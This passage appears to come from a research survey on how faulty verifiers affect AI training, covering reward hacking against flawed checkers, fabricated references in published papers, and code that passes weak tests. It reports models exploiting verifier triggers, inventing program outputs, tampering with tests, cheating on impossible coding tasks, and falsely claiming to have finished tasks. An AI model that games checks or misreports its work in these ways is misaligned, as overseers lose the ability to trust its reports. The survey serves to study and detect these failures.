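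Even whole-group noise may do more harm than it appears to. Plesner and colleagues measured an average loss of less than one point with up to 20% of groups reversed, but the 95% interval at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Training in that study penalized movement from the starting model and left out a common limit on the size of each update. Restoring that limit recovered about six points in a short test.

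### Mistakes a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these exactly, so the researchers could add mistakes to the verifier on purpose and still track the models' true accuracy. The table shows the share of 500 new sums that the models answered correctly after training.

| Mistake added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
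|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |

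Systematic false rejects did little harm because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at the start meant almost every answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repeated English words. Both then got better at arithmetic. A model that avoided the false reject was rewarded only if its answer was also right, so training still favored solving the problem.

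A false accept that the model can trigger removes that incentive. With the verifier that accepted near misses, almost every answer was passing by about step 50. Once every answer in a group passes, each has an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing more from them. Accuracy then stalls, as it did when the model started its answers with "Certainly". The arithmetic that followed was mostly correct, but a correct sum no longer earned any extra reward.

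Accepting the word "python" did far more damage because the model also changed how it answered when it used the word. It wrote a short program and made up the output without running it. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of the correct 79.637. The verifier accepted these answers because they contained the word, so training reinforced making up results.

To find out what separates a stall from a collapse, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo and about 60 three-word phrases. They measured how often the model used each phrase before training, and the phrase's "conditional advantage", the average advantage an accurate verifier would give to answers containing it. A positive value means these answers tend to be better than the model's others. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern.

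| Phrase the verifier always accepts | Share of answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

When a faulty checker rewards phrases associated with good answers, those phrases spread and make accuracy stall, whether they start out common or fairly rare. Phrases associated with bad answers cause a collapse if they start out common, but tend to disappear if they are rare. For example, "reason step by" and "let me verify" have almost the same conditional advantage, yet training on one ruined the model and training on the other barely affected it. Presumably the model was also being rewarded for correct answers and settled into answering without the rarer phrase before that phrase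 had been rewarded enough to spread.

The effect also depends on how often the verifier makes the mistake. When it accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit the mistake, and accuracy ended up close to the result with an accurate verifier. Gupta and Joshi's explanation is that the trigger's advantage was too low. At first the trick earns a reward half the time, while only about a fifth of honest attempts succeed. But honest attempts soon succeed more than half the time, and from then on the trick earns less reward than they do. When the verifier accepted these wrong answers 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but partly recovered after about step 100, which fits this explanation.

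The verifier's overall error rate was a poor guide to how much it harmed the models' accuracy. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, it initially accepted fewer wrong answers than when it allowed both. But the models trained this way ended up less accurate, probably because they learned to overshoot or undershoot.

The main results held up across three repeated runs, with two other training methods, and with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. However, the mistakes were artificial, and few real verifiers have a flaw as simple as word triggers that work on every question.

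Models exploit some verifiers that nobody has sabotaged. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that every model trained against a supervised process reward model, which scores the individual steps of an argument, learned to exploit it. Trained against an unsupervised version, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write one correct step and stop, which could earn a score of 0.99 without solving the problem. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, an LLM judge approved text with no content, which ruined five of ten training runs.

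### Shortcuts that models did not take

Other flaws were available throughout training, but the models did not make more use of them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP exercises. In one set of runs, the model earned rewards by passing the original tests, about three per exercise. In the other, it had to pass about 105 extra tests per exercise instead. Zhang chose the main comparison in advance and ran each version five times for 400 steps.

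Models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward but scored only 0.20 points lower on new exercises, with a plausible upper limit of 0.75 points for that gap. The training reward overstated the models' ability, but the weak tests did little measurable harm to that ability.

The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. About half of the programs that failed were wrong, and the rest failed for other reasons, including defects in the extra tests. On the exercise with the most wrong programs, all 55 were different, so the model had not settled on one successful trick. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes.

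This is close to the idealized training in the previous section, which left the ratio of right to invisibly wrong outputs unchanged. Zhang concludes that the tests selected for errors the model already made and did not teach it new ones. The "python" result probably differs because that checker's mistake applies more widely. A missing test for empty lists helps only programs that mishandle empty lists, whereas a word that always passes works on every question and is easy to learn.

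The result does not show that weak tests are harmless in general, because the models had only between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and the average may obscure a small loss. On new exercises whose original tests were known to miss errors, models trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse. However, Zhang had not planned that comparison, and the difference did not appear consistently in two other model families.

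Systematic mistakes can also lower accuracy without giving the model anything to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong.

Some models never find a shortcut that is open to them. Egashira and colleagues tried the "python" verifier on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. It never wrote the word during training, so it learned almost as it would have with an accurate verifier. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, models could earn rewards by overwriting the program that tested them, but only two of eight learned to. In another, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but never the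 other two.

A model that misses a shortcut early in training may still exploit it later. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which models tried to tamper with their tests, failed, went back to honest attempts, and later succeeded at tampering. This happened most readily when honest work earned few rewards. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up tampering in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. A short run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a checker is safe to train against, especially on tasks the model finds hard.

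### Which way verifiers err

False rejects are usually less dangerous in training than false accepts, so it matters which error a verifier tends to make. Programs that compare an answer with a key err mostly by rejecting right answers, while LLM judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi collected the rates below, which determine *J*.

| Verifier and material | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | *J* |
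|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching program, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| LLM judge, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| Weak LLM judge, medical criteria | 6.8% | 10.3% | 0.83 |
| Weak LLM judge, science criteria | 4.4% | 19.8% | 0.76 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

The MATH-500 judge and the reward model have fairly similar values of *J*, but the judge has many more false accepts for a model to discover. The reward model's 2.0% false-accept rate may be too low, because that test used artificially corrupted answers. A model in training might produce more convincing wrong answers.

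Answer-matching programs do much worse outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that these programs recognize 86% to 93% of correct answers to mathematics questions on average, but only 35% to 58% on general science. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and they had usually been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Settings also matter, since four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same correct answers written in other forms.

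Some rule-based verifiers are exceptions and accept wrong answers. One answer-matching program accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more. Test suites for code also compare outputs with expected values, but they mostly err by accepting wrong programs. Whether a verifier tends to accept wrong outputs or reject right ones depends on what it examines, so knowing that it is rule-based is not enough to predict its mistakes.

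A better judge can greatly improve training. Plesner and colleagues replaced MBPP's tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. Training reached a best score of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 using the real tests. They ran each judge only once, and the two judges differed in several ways, so the experiment can't be used to tell which kind of mistake caused the gap.

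A verifier's error rate can also change as the model it judges improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. That result compared different models rather than following one model through training, but it is a good reason to keep measuring a verifier on the outputs it is currently judging.

### How far the evidence reaches

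The evidence that models exploit faulty verifiers is convincing in a few settings but limited elsewhere. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, the trained models rarely have more than 32 billion parameters, and several of the main results come from a single run. Experiments with Llama show that the choice of model can matter a lot. Llama tolerated random noise far worse than Qwen, but Llama-3.1-8B resisted tampering with its tests even after training on examples that included some tampering.

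Larger models could be safer or more dangerous. They earn rewards honestly more often, which reduces the advantage of a shortcut, but they can also produce triggers that a weak model can't. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of agentic verification, where the verifier judges long tasks that a model carries out with tools. The evidence for that setting comes from audits of the verifiers, which can show that a shortcut exists but not how often a model would learn to take it.

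## Fabricated references

Most experiments on training with faulty checkers use mathematics or code, because the right answers are easy to establish. Researchers can also easily check whether a reference exists. Invented references have appeared in thousands of published papers, so researchers can count errors that real authors, reviewers and editors missed.

Invented references are a clear example of errors that pass quick checks, because their short, standard form is easy to imitate. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the fakes found in one audit fitted the topic, followed the right format, named real researchers and had believable dates. Few reviewers seem to check more than these features, since systematic reviews have found errors in about a quarter of the references in medical journal articles.

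Glancing at references was a reasonable way to check them when people wrote them. People get spellings and page numbers wrong, but *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* suggests that human researchers rarely invent a source. If so, a well-formatted reference used to be strong evidence that the source existed. It is weaker evidence now because language models can produce well-formatted references to sources that don't exist.

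Invented references survive mainly because nobody looks them up, even though one lookup is usually enough to tell whether a reference is real. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) checked references automatically against three scholarly databases, with a median response time of 1.2 seconds. A thorough check of most other AI work takes much more effort, so skipping it is easier to excuse.

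A lookup can also miss fabricated references if it only checks that the DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to an article online, works. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on mental health and found that 35 of its 176 references were invented. The model gave DOIs for 33 of the fakes, and 21 of those DOIs worked but led to unrelated articles. A program that only tested the DOIs would pass all 21, so the lookup has to compare titles as well.

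### How models come to invent a source

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on errors about facts that follow no pattern. For a model trained only to imitate text, the error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. References are less arbitrary, because a model can predict a paper's subject from its authors, but it can't infer the exact title, year and journal of a paper that barely appears in its training text.

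Several studies suggest that models invent more references on obscure subjects. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its references when asked about topics with a broad scientific consensus. Naser asked ten models for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" work, and every model invented more references when asked for recent work.

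Models may be more likely to fabricate an answer when they have a little information about a source than when they have none. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about real but obscure papers and artworks, and about made-up ones. The models declined to answer more often when the work was made up. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains some traces of an obscure paper, which encourage the model to guess, but none of a made-up paper. They also found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later in the same conversation.

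### Grading that rewards a guess

A model could say that it doesn't know a suitable source, but most tests discourage this. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the model scores 60 by admitting ignorance and 68 on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth might give that response less credit than a passable answer containing invented facts.

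They propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns 0. If the model has a probability *c* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *c*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *c*)*t*, which simplifies to *c* − *t*. Answering therefore beats "I don't know" only when the model's confidence is above the threshold.

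| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual grading) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.00 | −1.00 |

At a threshold of 75%, the paper's formula gives a penalty of 3, although the paper prints it as 2. The model in the earlier example would still score 60 by answering "I don't know". Guessing would lower its average score to −28, because it would gain 8 points and lose 96.

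Kalai and colleagues want the confidence threshold stated in each question so that a model can adjust to it. They also want the scoring rule used in the main benchmarks, because a model that improved on a separate test of invented facts could still lose points everywhere else for admitting ignorance. Their argument is based on incentives, and they did not train a model under the new rule to see whether it invented less.

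The rule also depends on a grader who notices wrong answers. Answering raises a model's expected score whenever the probability that the grader marks the answer right is above *t*. A model that invents a reference gets the point if the grader misses the fake, so with a threshold of 75%, inventing one would still raise its expected score if the grader caught fewer than a quarter of fakes. A grader who looks only at the format might well catch fewer than that. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that language models help to grade four of the ten benchmarks they examined and may sometimes mark a bluff as correct.

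### How many reach the literature

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before or without peer review, and from a sample of PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers.

They extracted the title of each reference and searched for it in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences in wording. This matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed items that were probably not academic works, such as web pages, leaving 2.33% unmatched. Cleaning up badly extracted titles reduced this to 1.54%, and they searched Google Scholar for the rest.

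A reference that fails all these searches may still be real, since databases omit some works and software misreads some titles. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not label individual references as fake. The share of unmatched references had been fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they treated that earlier share as the ordinary error rate and counted only the excess. The table shows their estimates for August 2025 and how much the share of papers with unmatched references had grown.

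| Archive | Invented share of all references | Invented references that month | Growth in papers with up to 10% of references unmatched | Growth in papers with at least 50% unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 3.6 points | 0.10 points |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 1.5 points | 0.17 points |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 7.4 points | 2.02 points |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 1.4 points | 0.02 points |

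They estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in the four archives in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued until December. They consider this estimate conservative. It may be, because they accepted a reference as real if several papers cited the same title, and so could have missed fakes that authors copied from each other. But anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate. Language models are probably the main cause. The timing fits, and invented references were more common in fields and individual papers whose wording suggested heavy use of AI, though this is only a correlation.

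Most affected papers contain only a few fakes among many real references, so spot checks are ineffective. If one reference in a list of 50 is fake, an editor who looks up five at random has a 10% chance of finding it. With two fakes, the chance of finding at least one is 19%. Looking up all 50 would be tedious for a person, but a program could do it in about a minute at the speed Naser measured.

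Existing safeguards stop few fabricated references. The moderators who screen arXiv submissions don't systematically check references, but they reject papers for other faults. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that invented references were about 4.5 times as common there as in accepted ones. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got through. Peer review left 85.3% of the invented references in place in the 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references that the team traced to their published versions. Among biomedical journals, the top tenth by impact had fewer invented references and the bottom tenth had more, but there was no clear trend in between.

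Publishing a fabricated reference also makes later lookups less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that match no real publication. A search for an invented title may therefore return an entry that seems to confirm the work exists. A careful lookup has to reach the work itself, or at least a record from its publisher.

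### What marks the fakes

Zhao and colleagues found that invented references list fewer authors on average than real ones, and that those authors are 22.2% less likely to match a known researcher's profile. Authors who do match tend to be prominent, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors listed in comparable real references. In many fields the most senior researcher is listed last, and invented references follow this convention less often.

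These averages can't show whether a particular reference exists, but a program can combine such clues. Naser trained a classifier on only the text of references. When tested on a language model whose output was not in the training data, the classifier had a 0.834 probability of scoring a random fake as more likely to be fabricated than a random real reference. Its scores might help people decide which references to look up first. If it replaced looking them up, it would be another cheap check, and a model trained to pass it could presumably learn to remove the clues.

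Agreement between models was a better sign that a reference was real. When at least three of Naser's ten models cited the same work, it existed 95.6% of the time. LLM judges tend to accept the same wrong answers, but models that invent references seem to invent different ones, just as three chatbots gave three different titles for Kalai's dissertation. Requiring agreement would probably favour famous papers over equally relevant obscure ones, though.

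### The audit in *The Lancet*

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a second large audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026, covering papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection from January 2023 to February 2026. The number of fake references rose from about 4 to about 57 per 10,000 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). The share of papers with at least one fake reference is lower because some papers have several. CIDRAP reports that this share rose from one in 2,828 papers in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026, or from about 3.5 to 36 per 10,000.

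Topaz's team checked references using the identifiers that link them to records in PubMed, a database of biomedical articles. A program compared the title in each reference with the linked record. When the two did not match, the team searched four databases for the reference and counted it as fabricated only if none of them contained it. Among 97.1 million references, they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. They estimated that 91% of the references their system flagged as fabricated really were.

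Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. At about 39 checked references per paper, the *Lancet* rate for late 2025 is roughly 0.013% of references, a twentieth of the 0.27% in the other audit. The method probably explains much of the gap. As *Practical Neurology* notes, the *Lancet* audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier and did not measure how many fakes it missed. Invented references may be especially likely to lack a working identifier, in which case the audit excluded many of them. The *Lancet* rate is therefore best read as a minimum. The audit's trend is more informative. It shows the steep rise beginning in mid-2024, as Zhao and colleagues also found.

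One of the papers that Topaz's team found, published in a cancer journal in 2025, was about ways to connect the ureters to a piece of bowel so that urine can leave the body by a new route. Of the 30 references the team checked, 18 did not exist. CIDRAP reports that each fake was about this narrow surgical topic, named real urologists, and was dated 2023 or 2024. A specialist reading the list would have recognized the names, and the recent dates would have explained why the articles were unfamiliar.

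Anyone who looked up three of this paper's 30 references at random would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, so it seems likely that no author, reviewer or editor tried. Such cases may also have causes other than carelessness with AI. In one surgical journal, the same two authors appeared on 11 papers with 15 fake references in total, which suggests a paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent or poor manuscripts.

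At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes an exception in which the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* retracted an article that had falsely cited six scholars, then wrote to them to apologize. One of them, the Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson, suspects that most invented references are never discovered.

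### Whether current models still do it

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references, compared with 18% for GPT-4.

Naser's more recent audit found higher rates of invented references than GPT-4's for most models, ranging from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But most of the ten models were small and cheap, and they had to answer without searching the web. The matching was also strict, and eight of 75 references it classified as invented turned out to be real. Newer models did not always do better, since Claude Haiku 3.5 had a lower rate (48.8%) than Haiku 4.5. The two GPT-5 models had the lowest rates and also offered the fewest references, as one would expect if they hold back when unsure.

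Fan and colleagues put difficult research questions to two of the strongest models of early 2026. Search cut the share of claims with a nonexistent or incorrect reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2, and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Kalai and colleagues explain that some of these errors might remain because the usual grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing convincing.

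The newest results are better still. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated 50 published experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references in response to Walters and Wilder's prompts, but some other models still did. Queen and Zou class the original finding as "expired", meaning that across their models the effect has fallen to a fifth of its original size or less, which for a rate of 55% would be 11% or lower. Later in November, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) ran a headline suggesting that invented references "may be a thing of the past".

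That seems plausible for the best current models on ordinary topics, but the published literature will take longer to recover. Biomedical papers typically appear 100 to 200 days after submission, so many papers published in late 2026 were drafted in the first half of the year. Some authors will keep using weaker models, and the fake references already in print will stay there unless publishers remove them. The *Lancet* audit found that the rate was still rising in early 2026. Queen and Zou also found that models still invent facts in specialized fields, though less than before.

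### Real sources that do not support the claim

A real reference can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. Fan and colleagues describe a model that cited the paper introducing SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and wrote that the set covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper in fact requires questions whose answers do not change over time. The title, authors and year were all correct, so checking that the reference existed would not have revealed the error.

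To measure such errors, Fan and colleagues instructed models to cite a source for every factual claim and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. A program then split the answers into individual claims, fetched the full text of the cited sources where possible, and checked whether each source existed and supported the claim. The table gives the results for research questions. The middle percentage column is the total minus the first column, and the last column is the share of faulty claims that a perfect check of the references alone would catch.

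| Model | Reference does not exist or is incorrect | Reference is sound but does not support the claim | All faulty claims | Caught by checking references alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% | 24% |

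With search, both models made fewer errors that looking up a reference would detect. GPT-5.2's unsupported claims hardly changed, while Claude's fell by half. The errors that remained in both models were harder to find by lookup. Even when the searching models' references were sound, the source failed to support about half of GPT-5.2's claims and a quarter of Claude's. A reader who confirmed only that the source existed may therefore often have trusted a claim it didn't support.

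The models probably differ partly because they cited different kinds of sources. GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many of which were available mainly as PDFs that the models could not open from the search results. Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, which are easier to read and summarize correctly. A model that has seen only a paper's title and abstract can easily get details wrong even when it gets the topic right.

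The rates are not typical of everyday use, because Fan and colleagues chose hard questions and based half of the research questions on papers with 5 to 30 citations. Both models are now out of date. An unsupported claim may also be true, with the evidence in another source. The experiment does not establish that training on human approval causes these errors, since it compared models with and without search and did not follow a model through training. It does show that the errors are common among outputs that would pass an existence check. Zhao and colleagues, whose own audit could not detect these errors, believe they are more widespread than invented references.

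They also take much longer to find. Two postgraduate students spent around ten hours checking just over 120 claims for Fan and colleagues, about five minutes per claim, because they had to understand the papers first. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of judgements about whether a source supported a claim. The automated judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of judgements about references but only 87.9% of those about support, so the measured rates are somewhat uncertain. If the author had to supply the supporting passage, the search would be shorter, but somebody would still have to read it and decide whether it supports the claim.

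## Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

Code is easier to check than a citation in that a computer can run it. Test suites often finish in seconds, and developers use them to train models, choose among several attempts and measure progress. The errors that remain in AI-written code are therefore mostly ones that tests miss.

### What a test suite certifies

Passing every test shows only how a program behaves on the tested inputs. How well that predicts its behavior on other inputs depends on which inputs the developers chose to test.

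Suppose a model has to write a function that tells whether a year is a leap year. In the modern calendar, years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that century years must be divisible by 400. The model writes a function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

| Year tested | Correct answer | Function's answer | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
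| 2023 | Not a leap year | Not a leap year | Pass |
| 2024 | Leap year | Leap year | Pass |
| 2000 | Leap year | Leap year | Pass |
| 1900 | Not a leap year | Leap year | Fail |

A developer who wrote only the first three tests would accept this function and might think the test for 2000 covered century years.

The function is wrong for three years in every 400, or 0.75% of inputs. A program that is wrong on a share *e* of inputs passes *n* randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, so this function would pass 100 random tests 47% of the time. A developer would need about 400 random tests to have a 95% chance of catching the error, but one who remembers the century rule could catch it with a single test.

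Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found a similar gap in the tests for a more advanced program. One task in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark for AI agents that work through a computer's command line, involves an adaptive rejection sampler, which draws random numbers from a given probability distribution. The benchmark's verifier tested the sampler only on the standard normal distribution, a symmetric bell curve. An agent on the public leaderboard passed with a sampler that was wrong for skewed distributions, which have a longer tail on one side. More samples from the bell curve would probably not have revealed the error, but a test on one skewed distribution could have.

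### Bugs, fitted code and interference

A wrong program can pass its tests because it has an ordinary bug the tests don't cover, because someone fitted it to the tests, or because someone interfered with the tests.

| How the program passes | In the leap-year example | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | The function lacks the century rule | The code follows a general rule that fails on some class of inputs |
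| Code fitted to the tests | The function stores the answers for 2023, 2024 and 2000 | The code contains values from the tests and fails on similar new inputs |
| Interference | The agent changes the expected answer for 1900 | An untouched copy of the tests gives a different result |

Human programmers write ordinary bugs too, and a model can write them without any training on tests. But fitted code and interference are useful only for passing the tests, so they are signs of optimization on the tests, either during training or while an agent works on the task.

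Rajan found ordinary-looking bugs among patches (proposed changes to a program) that had passed their tests and become training data. One patch loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have loaded. Another removed security checks from a service that issues login tokens. The data also included code fitted to the tests, such as a patch that made an exception for the exact item the test examined.

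Ordinary bugs are sometimes hard to tell apart from code fitted to the tests. In one case that Rajan called borderline, the problem description mentioned an empty list, and the patch handled empty lists but no other empty collections. A hurried programmer might well have written the same patch. Testing other empty collections shows that the patch is incomplete, but not whether the tests influenced how it was written.

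Interference is easier to prevent. Developers can keep the tests out of the agent's reach and run a clean copy at the end, so changes to the agent's own copy have no effect. Rajan told a model to attack the testing machinery of Terminal-Bench 4.1, a later version of the benchmark, and the only successful attack bypassed a proof checker.

Developers could also ask another model to look for cheating in a record of the agent's work. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this on 517 realistic coding sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5, of which 249 were honest. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it compared several. The score is a macro F1, which counts both missed cheats and false alarms, and tossing a coin on an evenly split set would score about 50%.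 The models had more trouble with cheats that depended on the meaning of the code than with those visible in its form, while human reviewers did well on both. Newer models may do better, but these results give little reason to rely on a model's reading of a session when a clean test run is possible.

### Tasks that no honest program can pass

Researchers can separate cheating from ordinary bugs by giving models impossible tasks. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini took tasks from existing coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the leap-year example, the instructions would stay the same, but one test would pass only if the program classified 2023 as a leap year. A program that follows the instructions must fail, so the pass rate measures how often a model violates the instructions to satisfy the tests.

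Anthropic has also given its models impossible coding tasks. According to results that Bowkis and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, including failed attempts. Telling it not to exploit the tests reduced the rate to 12.5%. Opus 4.6 had the same default rate, but the instruction reduced it only to 37.5%.

The instruction's effect suggests that some of the default rate comes from ambiguity. Programmers often treat tests as the definitive statement of what a program should do, and a model may do the same when tests and instructions conflict. It's harder to excuse the 12.5% that remained after Opus 4.7 was told not to exploit the tests.

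These rates don't apply to ordinary work, where a model can also pass by solving the problem. Opus 4.7 is also several releases old, so its rate may be a poor guide to the newest models. A model given an impossible task can also falsely claim to have completed it. Bowkis and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.5 did this in 29% of samples.

### How stronger tests change the results

EvalPlus, the 2023 project that produced the HumanEval+ tests used by Stroebl and colleagues, provided an early measurement of weak tests. It expanded HumanEval's test set to 80 times its original size. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered models' pass rates, and that the largest drop ranged from 19.3% to 28.9% depending on how many attempts each model had. The project also found errors in about 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions.

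Rajan examined harder tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem description and the project's code, then writes a patch without seeing the tests. Each task has a reference fix that a person wrote and the project accepted.

The audit covered 49 tasks from two of the projects. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the description, the tests that a fix had to pass and the start of the reference fix, and asked for up to three patches that would pass without solving the problem. Rajan then ran the patches and compared those that passed with the reference fix, first line by line and then by running both on 6 to 12 other inputs. A task counted as exploitable if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix.

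Sonnet 4 produced passing patches for 14 tasks, but on three it only reproduced the reference fix, leaving 11 exploitable tasks (22.4%). With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share averaged 57.8% over three runs. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference fix, the share was 32.0%, and 31% of its passing patches still matched the fix. Some of those fixes may have been in its training data, but solving a small problem is also often the easiest way to pass its tests.

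A patch that behaves differently from the reference fix may still be acceptable, because a description can allow several solutions. Counting only differences on inputs that the description mentions lowers the share of exploitable tasks to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. By either count, the stronger model found more gaps in the same tests, so a test suite that one model fails to exploit may still be exploitable by its successor.

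These figures describe what the tests would accept from a model instructed to fool them. Rajan also examined training data and leaderboard entries to find out how often wrong work passes without such instructions.

| Work that had passed its tests | Number checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training data from SWE-smith | 873 | 6.9% |
| Training data from R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% |
| Training data from Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% |
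| Leaderboard of DeepSWE 1.1, five top models | 1,344 | 0.9% |
| Leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2, mostly weakly tested tasks | 142 | 2.8% |

After a program showed that a patch and the reference fix gave different results, language models decided whether the patch was wrong. For SWE-smith, the two main reviewers agreed that 6.4% of the patches were wrong, and at least one of them judged 10.5% wrong. Developers had trained a coding model on this data, so the model learned from some wrong fixes, although Zhang's experiment with leaky tests suggests that the damage may be small.

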